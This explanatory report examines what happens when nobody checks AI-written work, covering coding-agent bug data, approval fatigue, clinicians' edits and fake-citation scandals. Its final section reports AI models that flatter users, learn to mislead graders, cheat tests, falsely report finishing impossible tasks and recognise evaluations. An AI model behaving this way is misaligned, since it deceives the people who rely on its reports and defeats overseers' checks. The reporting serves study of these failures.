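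Finding out whether AI-written code is worse requires counting what goes wrong after it is merged. Faros, which sells software for tracking developer teams, bases its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) on two years of records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) and *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* give further results on the change from low to high AI adoption.

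| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +34% |
| Size of pull requests | +51% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | about three times as many |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31% |

Bugs per pull request rose by 28% while the size of pull requests rose by 51%, so the number of bugs for a given amount of code fell by about 15% (1.28 ÷ 1.51 = 0.85). Incidents, meaning failures in running software that someone has to deal with, roughly doubled even after allowing for the size of pull requests. Size may still be part of the problem, because larger changes may be harder to review and more likely to break something else.

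The 31% rise in merges without review is relative. If teams previously merged 10% of pull requests without review, they would now merge about 13% that way. And if Faros counted the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share of all merges, some of the rise would come from higher volume.

Greptile, which sells AI code review, reaches a more favorable conclusion. It reports that early signs such as revert rates, the share of changes that someone later undoes, suggest agents may already compete with human programmers in serious projects. Worry about AI code makes both companies' products more attractive, so Greptile's favorable finding is a little more credible. But revert rates reflect only the faults that someone noticed, and faults in a program that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

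Even so, errors are unusually easy to notice in software, because programs crash, automatic tests fail and customers complain. If errors in the lender's risk reports rose as much as Faros found that incidents did, there might be no record of it.

### Letting an agent act without approval

Coding agents also take actions on a user's computer, such as running commands or deleting files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally prompted the user to approve many of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched approvals off or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about commands.

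People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In an earlier Anthropic study described by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

A careful reviewer could approve 97% of requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. To distinguish trust from inattention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people at work may be more careful. But the decline within a session suggests that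 frequent approvals reduce attention.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections were probably changes of mind rather than corrections, but they show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. An office that can't verify every AI report might get more from questioning the plan, by asking, for example, which subsidiaries the query will cover, than from approving each step.

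In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product can safely work alone, and the only real sessions it compared were ones its safety systems had already flagged. More important for unchecked work, the check looks for harmful actions rather than wrong results, so it wouldn't stop an agent that left a subsidiary out of a database query.

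### Drafts that clinicians use, change or ignore

Hospital records show whether clinicians used an AI draft and what they changed in it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 clinicians at a large New York health system, where AI drafted replies to patients' messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Clinicians used the drafts for 19.4% of messages, presumably counting only messages that someone answered, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the instructions to the AI.

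The AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. Errors in those drafts could not reach a patient, but the drafts still gave clinicians more to read. Replies went out 6.76% faster with the system, although clinicians took slightly more steps to send them.

Low use is mildly reassuring because it means these clinicians didn't send whatever the AI gave them, but it doesn't show that they caught its errors. A physician may reject a correct draft for being too long and send a faulty one that reads well. Physicians in the study did prefer shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, but neither length nor empathy shows whether a draft is accurate. The experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, is better evidence of whether physicians catch errors.

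*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth study of what clinicians would have to change in AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians, and compared drafts from the health system's own tool and six other AI models with what physicians would write. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask a useful question. When a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux reported persistent nausea, one AI draft suggested a change of diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

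The pregnancy question is another example of an omission, which people find hard to notice in spreadsheets and medical notes. A clinician who read only the advice about diet would see nothing false in it. But the comparison measures how far the drafts differ from physicians' replies, not how often they are wrong. Nobody had checked the physicians' replies either, and a draft can differ from one and still be good advice. The researchers also trained models to write more as physicians do, which reduced the estimated editing by 26%. They have not yet measured how long the editing takes.

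In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations. The 200 notes, by 73 clinicians at a California medical center, had an average of nine changes each. Most of the changes concerned medical facts. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. A passage could count under more than one heading. One clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

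The clinicians worked more carefully than the lender's manager did. They also had the advantage of having been in the room, so they could compare the draft with their own memory of the visit, much as the transcriptionists in the Zhou study could compare theirs with a recording. A person who receives an AI-written risk report has no such memory of the loan book.

The study can't show how often clinicians edit, because Guo and colleagues selected only notes with edits. Some edits added a detail that nobody had mentioned aloud, and others replaced a patient's words with medical terms, so not every edit was a correction. To estimate the detection rate, someone would need to compare the signed notes with the recordings and count the errors that remain.

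### What auditors know about their own tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest British audit firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality, even though regulators already inspect the firms' work. The tools included ordinary data analysis and some AI. All six firms tested tools before auditors used them. After that, firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licenses.

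The firms answered the FRC's questions in 2024, when their generative AI was limited to aids such as chatbots. The FRC noted that their practices might have changed since. By July 2026, the FRC's annual review reported that some firms were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write up the results, though the FRC had seen only limited use of it in the audits it inspected over the past year. The FRC now plans to examine how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI, so the best evidence may come in 2027.

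The share of inspected British audits that needed no more than limited improvements didn't change in 2025/26, while inspection results at the six largest American firms improved (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Neither result separates the effect of AI from that of changes in staff, training, clients or inspectors. To separate them, a firm would have to record which procedures auditors carried out with AI, then reinspect a sample of those alongside similar procedures done without it.

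The FRC's own website has a small example of unchecked AI work. AI converted the 2025 review from a PDF into a web page, and a warning at the top says that "No human verification has been conducted" and refers readers who need certainty to the PDF. This seems a sensible way to publish unchecked work, because readers know that nobody has checked it and can compare any sentence with the original. Few internal reports include such a warning or give readers an original to compare.

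### Why output can rise while quality goes unrecorded

Companies can count tasks, documents and hours much more easily than errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users on business plans who adopted its automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests. In Faros' records, completed tasks rose by 34%. Neither figure measures how much useful work the extra output contains. If a programmer completes a task badly and a colleague completes another to repair it, the count goes up by two.

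Estimates of time saved have a more serious bias. Frey, an economist at Oxford, calls the time people spend checking AI output a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). In the simplest form of the idea,

net time saved = drafting time saved − checking time

Suppose AI cuts the time to draft the lender's risk report from 16 hours to 4, and verifying the draft takes 5 hours. A team that verifies saves 7 hours per report, while one that skips verification saves 12. A manager who looks only at hours will conclude that the second team uses AI better. This comparison omits the cost of that team's undetected errors, which is usually missing from the company's records too.

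Frey expects the need to check AI's work to keep productivity gains small, and cites national figures to argue that no boom has started. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder grew by 0.2% over the year. The two figures cover different periods, so the adjustment doesn't account for the whole gap between them. Both predate the AI models of late 2026.

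Results vary more in studies of particular jobs. Frey cites a customer support study in which AI raised productivity by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI. Support answers are fairly standard and easy to evaluate, while the programmers spent much of their time prompting, waiting and correcting. This difference fits the verification tax, but people checked the work in these studies. Where nobody checks AI output, the tax doesn't apply, so Frey's argument can't explain why such work would fail to raise productivity.

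Earnings data from Denmark show similarly little change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with official employment records. AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. The data end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks alone.

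Productivity would probably also stay flat if the work had little value to begin with. National statistics count what companies sell, not the reports they write for themselves. Suppose the lender produces $100 million of services a year with 500,000 hours of work, or $200 an hour. If AI triples the number of internal reports and nobody uses the extra ones, output per hour stays at $200. If the lender instead keeps the same number of reports and cuts 10,000 hours of writing, output per hour rises by 2%, to about $204. In both cases, errors in the reports don't affect the statistics, at least until one causes a loss.

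A company's measured productivity could therefore rise while its reports get worse, or stay flat while they improve. Productivity figures are a better indication of whether the company cut hours. If AI now writes reports that nobody needed and productivity is still flat, the people who used to write them have probably moved to other work of little value or are producing more reports.

### Whether people are still learning to check

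Economic models predict that AI will reduce the supply of experienced checkers by taking over the work people learn from. The best-known direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after.

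| Colonoscopies | Number | Doctors found at least one precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is larger than chance would normally produce, and it fits the idea that doctors who get used to AI look less carefully without it. But the doctors also found fewer growths with AI than they had before it was introduced. Since trials generally find that AI improves detection, something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge. If so, the effect might be easier to reverse.

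Evidence on junior workers covers far more people but is less direct. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The 13% figure adjusts for shocks that affected whole companies, but other changes that hit young workers in these occupations could still explain part of it.

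The models predict this pattern at an early stage, when companies have fewer beginners but as many experienced staff as before. Nobody in these studies tested how well young workers find errors, so the pattern doesn't measure their ability to check work.

Accounts from workplaces suggest that experienced staff are already under strain. *Like drinking from a firehose*, by Tate and Yang, reports on a panel discussion with people from industry. Panelists said that drafting a document used to take about 80% of the total effort and reviewing it 20%, and that AI had reversed the proportions. This can happen without any extra reviewing. If drafting takes 8 hours and reviewing 2, and AI cuts the drafting to half an hour, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer's workload grows only if drafts get worse or more numerous. The panelists reported a higher volume, and said that reviewers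 sometimes let documents through because they couldn't keep up.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) lists the erosion of human expertise among the risks of AI in auditing, but sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. Some British firms now hire for curiosity and a willingness to question, partly because staff might rely too much on automated output. It is too early to know whether people hired this way find more errors.

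When nobody checks a piece of work, a shortage of people who can check it has no immediate effect. The shortage would matter to the lender if it decided to redo a sample of old risk reports, perhaps after property prices fell. By then, the analysts who learned the loan book by writing those reports may have left, and their replacements may never have written a query by hand.

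## Cases in which unchecked AI errors came to light

Some AI errors have become public after everyone who handled the work missed them. News reports, court rulings and official letters record who found them and what happened next. Most of the well-documented cases involve citations of articles, books or court decisions that don't exist.

### Deloitte's report on a welfare system

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an automated system that penalizes jobseekers for missing their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte's AI fiasco*. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleagues with works they hadn't written. Accounting Times reported more than a dozen of these fabrications.

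On August 22, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report, a journalist sent some of the concerns about it to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The query and the letters that followed are in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information). Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages in all, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the journalist, cited it for a point it didn't make. Fortune (2025) reports that the document also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

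The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyze computer code. Deloitte's staff also used it to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations, tasks that seem clerical. Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but the staff didn't follow it. Apparently nobody at Deloitte or the department looked up the references before publication, since a search for Crawford's supposed books would have shown that they don't exist.

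The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, and a corrected report replaced the original on September 26, twelve weeks after the date on the original. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) told readers that the new version contained a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Deloitte's letter to the department shows that the firm had also rewritten the faulty summary of the court case.

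Deloitte stood by all its findings and recommendations. It may have been right, but it was judging its own work, and correcting the references doesn't test whether the recommendations were sound. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes another Deloitte report, on healthcare for a Canadian province, that cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

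### Fake citations in court

Courts have produced the longest list of known cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list grew from 149 cases on June 9, 2025 to 690 on December 16 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By October 10, 2026 it had reached 2,184, with 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The average rose from just under three new cases a day in the first period to five a day in the second.

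Reports of fake citations may be growing because lawyers are submitting more of them or because more people are looking for them. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the lack of older cases is weak evidence, because lawyers check citations in current disputes and have little reason to reopen old ones.

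While defending the state's law against deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) in elections, Minnesota's attorney general submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and misinformation expert. Hancock had drafted it with GPT-4o, and two of the articles it cited didn't exist. The attorney general's office hadn't noticed, but the opposing lawyers did, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*.

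Hancock stood by the substance of his declaration, but the judge excluded all of it in January 2025. The judge also held that lawyers may have to ask their expert witnesses whether they used AI, according to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

Opposing lawyers are close to ideal checkers because they must answer a filing by a deadline, can look up a citation in minutes, and help their client by finding a fake one. Courts are also starting to adopt rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

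### Two government policies in 2026

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports, and the government published it on April 10, 2026. On April 24, the organization Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day, News24 reported that it contained fictitious references. Editors at three journals told News24 that they had never published the articles attributed to their journals, according to The Next Web. Malatsi withdrew the draft on April 26.

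At least six of the AI policy's 67 references were fictitious, and the department's own processes had flagged none of them, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Two officials, whom the department suspended, later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department's director-general said the references came from a translated Chilean document, but did not confirm that the fake ones did. The title of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) comes from Malatsi's account of the failure.

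A panel of seven outside experts is now reviewing the policy and its evidence. The public won't see a new draft before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*), so the fake references have delayed the policy by at least 11 months. News24 soon found a second case in a white paper on immigration, which the Cabinet had also approved (Legalbrief, 2026, *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper*).

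In June 2026, the US health department issued new conditions for grants to prevent teen pregnancy. Every program had to teach "body literacy", and the department cited seven articles in support. Two counties and other organizations sued, and one of their lawyers looked up all seven. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two didn't exist and three had never appeared in the journals named. The lawyer found the real articles that the department might have meant by those three, but they didn't support its claims. One was about infection rates among adults with several partners.

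In August a judge temporarily blocked the new conditions because the department had offered too little evidence for them (HealthDay, 2026). The judge called faulty citations like the department's a hallmark of AI, but nobody has confirmed that the department used it. The faulty citations mattered more here than in the Deloitte report because Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for approaches that rigorous studies had already shown to work, and the department didn't have the evidence this required.

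### References in scientific papers

In September 2025, *PNAS*, a leading American scientific journal, published a commentary on the aging brain with more than a dozen references, most of which don't appear in any public database. The two authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn article ID numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the journal's editors noticed citations they couldn't verify. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026.

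Research papers are the only area where someone has estimated how common invented references are. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The share without a match, mostly due to formatting problems or obscure sources, was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025, these made up between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three large collections of papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

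They also estimated how many of these invented references the usual checks stop. Moderation at arXiv, a large preprint archive, stopped about 21%. In biology preprints that journals went on to publish, about 15% were gone from the published version. Both rates are lower than the share of planted major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found. The comparison is a little unfair, since arXiv's moderators don't systematically audit references and can stop a fake one only by rejecting the whole paper, often for other faults.

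Researchers who confirm each fabricated citation individually count far fewer than those who estimate the total. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in biomedical papers over several years. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,100 in August 2025 alone for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The studies covered different papers and used different methods, but strict confirmation probably explains part of the gap. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented.

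AI researchers make the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found such citations in nearly 300 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026). Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

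### Who found the errors

In another case, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on the benefits of AI in 2025, according to Moon (2026) in *A report on the benefits of AI*. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 after organizations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, attributed the errors to AI.

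| Document | Who exposed the error | Time from release to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report | An academic who knew the cited scholars | Under 2 months | Partial refund and a corrected report |
| Minnesota declaration | Opposing lawyers | During the case | The court excluded it |
| South African AI policy | An outside organization and a news outlet | 2 weeks | The minister withdrew it |
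| US grant conditions | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Under 3 months | The court blocked them temporarily |
| KPMG report | Organizations that it described, and GPTZero | At least 5 months | KPMG withdrew it |
| *PNAS* commentary | The journal's editors | Up to 9 months | The journal retracted it |

Outsiders exposed the error in five of the six cases. *PNAS* is the exception, although its editors also missed the problem until after publication. Most of the outsiders had something to gain or knew the subject unusually well, but News24 needed only a reason to look up the references.

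The public rarely hears about errors that an organization catches before releasing a document. The table would therefore not include the AI mistakes that, according to the Workiva survey, internal audits caught in time. For this reason, the cases can't show that outsiders find more errors than insiders do, but they do show that an error can pass through several layers of approval even when a few minutes of searching would have exposed it.

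These cases also suggest that organizations should check for AI use in formatting and editing. AI was used to format citations at Deloitte and in the *PNAS* paper, and the South African officials used it for editing, so a manager who asked only whether AI did the analysis would have missed all three.

### Why most known cases involve references

Anyone can look up a reference, and failing to find it is strong evidence of an error. A wrong assumption or a missing consideration is much harder to spot. UBS could recognize a false statement in KPMG's report, but the lender's risk report never mentions the missing subsidiary, so it contains no false statement about it for an outsider to recognize.

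Known cases give a distorted picture of AI errors. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI-written reports contain an invented reference and 60 others rest on a wrong assumption. Outsiders expose 10 of the invented references and one of the wrong assumptions. Invented references make up 10 of the 11 known errors, or 91%, but only 25% of all errors. Dividing the known errors by the number of reports gives an error rate of 1.1%, when the true rate is 8%.

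The known cases give a minimum number of errors but don't show how often errors occur. Charlotin says the database doesn't track all the fake citations in court filings, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI. Most of the known errors in references are also the kind that is easiest to detect. Zhao and colleagues think that real works cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented titles, and there is no reliable way yet to detect these miscitations in bulk. In the Deloitte and grant cases, people discovered such misuse only because they were already looking up references that seemed wrong.

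Known cases also make AI look worse compared with people. Newspapers are likely to report that a government's AI policy cites sources invented by AI, but they seldom report that a human analyst got a source's title wrong.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of reports and another finds 15, and 10 of these are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If that reviewer also finds half of all errors, the 15 must be half of the total, so there are 30. In general,

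estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

One reviewer found 20 errors and the other found 15, including 10 that both found, so the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. Small numbers make the estimate rough. With 8 errors in common, the estimated total would be 37.5, and with 12 it would be 25.

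A bigger problem is that the method assumes the reviewers' chances of finding an error are unrelated. Some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, as Panko found with spreadsheets. Suppose a set of reports contains 40 errors, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors, 13 of which are on both lists, so together they find 23. The formula estimates a total of about 25, which suggests that only 2 errors remain, when 17 do.

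Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. For the risk report, the lender would get a better estimate if one reviewer started from the loan database and the other from the list of companies it owns. Two AI reviewers may share even more blind spots than two people, as a later section discusses. False alarms make the estimate too high because they lengthen both reviewers' lists but seldom appear on both, so someone has to confirm that each reported error is real before using the formula.

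### Whether these cases show correction working

The same cases could also be read as reassuring. South Africa's minister withdrew the policy within 16 days, Deloitte corrected its report within 12 weeks, and the Minnesota court never relied on Hancock's declaration. If Deloitte and Hancock were right that their conclusions still held, some of the errors may not have been material. Reports written by people also contain bad references, and re-examination of human work has found many other errors.

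A list of exposed errors will always make correction look effective, because it leaves out the uncorrected ones. Scientific papers allow a fairer test, since Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references whether or not anyone had noticed them, and most of those references remained. Papers are also public and their references are easy to search for, neither of which is true of an internal report.

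Zhao and colleagues argue that careful scholars should almost never cite a title that doesn't exist, and the rise in such citations since 2022 suggests that AI has made this error much more common. Writers also misused real sources long before AI, but nobody has made a similar comparison for that error. Authors probably catch some of the fake references. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, AI models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced, far above the rates in finished papers, though authors also find many references without AI.

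Invented references may become rarer as checking them gets easier. The *Science* family of journals already uses automated tools to check references, and a spokesperson said the journals had found no fake ones in their published papers, according to 李 and 梅. If other organizations do the same, there will be fewer scandals like Deloitte's, but the number of wrong assumptions in their reports could stay the same. The lender's 18% property figure would pass such a check because it has no reference to look up.

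## What AI systems learn when their graders cannot check

A wrong assumption is harder to expose than an invented reference. AI developers face this problem before any office uses their models, because they train models partly by scoring the models' work. If the graders can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

### How scores shape a model

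OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts and the developer scores them. Over many rounds, the training software adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored high and fewer like those that scored low.

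Scores can come from people, automatic tests or other AI models. People are slow and expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and do the rest of the scoring. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people favored long, confident answers, the reward model will probably give such answers high scores too.

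A small calculation shows when this rewards bluffing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to work that it accepts, 0 to work that it rejects, and half a point to an answer that openly leaves part of the task unfinished. The model can also hand in something that looks complete. If p is the chance that this is right, and q the chance that the grader recognizes a wrong answer, then

average score for looking complete = 1 − (1 − p) × q

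With p at 20% and q at 80%, an answer that looks complete scores 0.36 on average, so training favors the honest partial answer. If q is only 30%, about the share of planted major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, looking complete scores 0.76, and training favors bluffing. Training begins to favor bluffing when q falls below 62.5%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whichever answer scores higher. This is one way g in the deterrence condition can be positive for an AI agent.

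People also learn from bosses who can't check their work. An analyst whose manager praises clear charts will make clearer charts. But the analyst works for one manager at a time, while a habit a model learns in training appears in every copy of the model, including those used by customers who check carefully.

### An early experiment and its flaws

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on human judges. In one task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students, who could run it and write their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The judges evaluated work the models produced before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which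 was which.

| Task and source of scores in training | Wrong answers that judges accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were right about as often as before, but judges accepted more of their answers. The judges spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become less careful. The trained reading-comprehension models made up more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the simple ones that students tended to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong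 answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. In the reading task, the code gave the model only about the first tenth of a typical passage, so it usually had no way to find the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. After they fixed these problems in one version of the reading task, training made the model more accurate. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they still think that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

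The experiment is still a fair illustration of what can happen when a grader can't check, because its reward model is never given the passage. It is poor evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, and the effect sizes in the table are probably too large. Its relevance to office work depends on how often real graders are in a similar position, such as scoring a risk report without access to the loan ledger.

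### An update that users liked

A commercial product gives clearer evidence that approval can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a new source of scores, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

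Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update. It began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

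The ratings accurately measured what users liked, but not whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI found this fault quickly because flattery is easy to notice once many people are using a model. The same kind of training error could last much longer in office work, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to a well-formatted table without noticing that a subsidiary is missing has no reason to complain later.

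### Overselling and false reports of completion

More recent evidence concerns agents that carry out long tasks and then report on what they did. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published a detailed account titled *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It draws mostly on his experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often oversold their work, left out problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. This happened mainly on large or difficult tasks that no program could easily check.

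In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handles several jobs at once, so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't. In another case, a script for setting up new machines ended in error messages, and the model reported only that the task was done.

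Greenblatt guesses that graders in training couldn't check such tasks well, so models would have scored better by silently skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

He acknowledges that his experience is unusual. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. He also writes that a human colleague who behaved this way would seem pathologically dishonest. Such dishonesty may be more common among people than he implies, since the survey by Hinds and colleagues found that some workers knowingly deliver AI output they believe is wrong.

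OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks and no special instructions, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

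These rates apply only when models can't succeed at a task, which is a small part of ordinary work. If 1% of the tasks in an office were impossible, a rate of 29% would produce about 3 false reports in every 1,000 tasks. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as deception. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition reduced an earlier model's rate on the impossible task from 57% to 2.1%. In 22% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5 wrote something that suggested it had recognized an evaluation, so it may behave better or worse at work.

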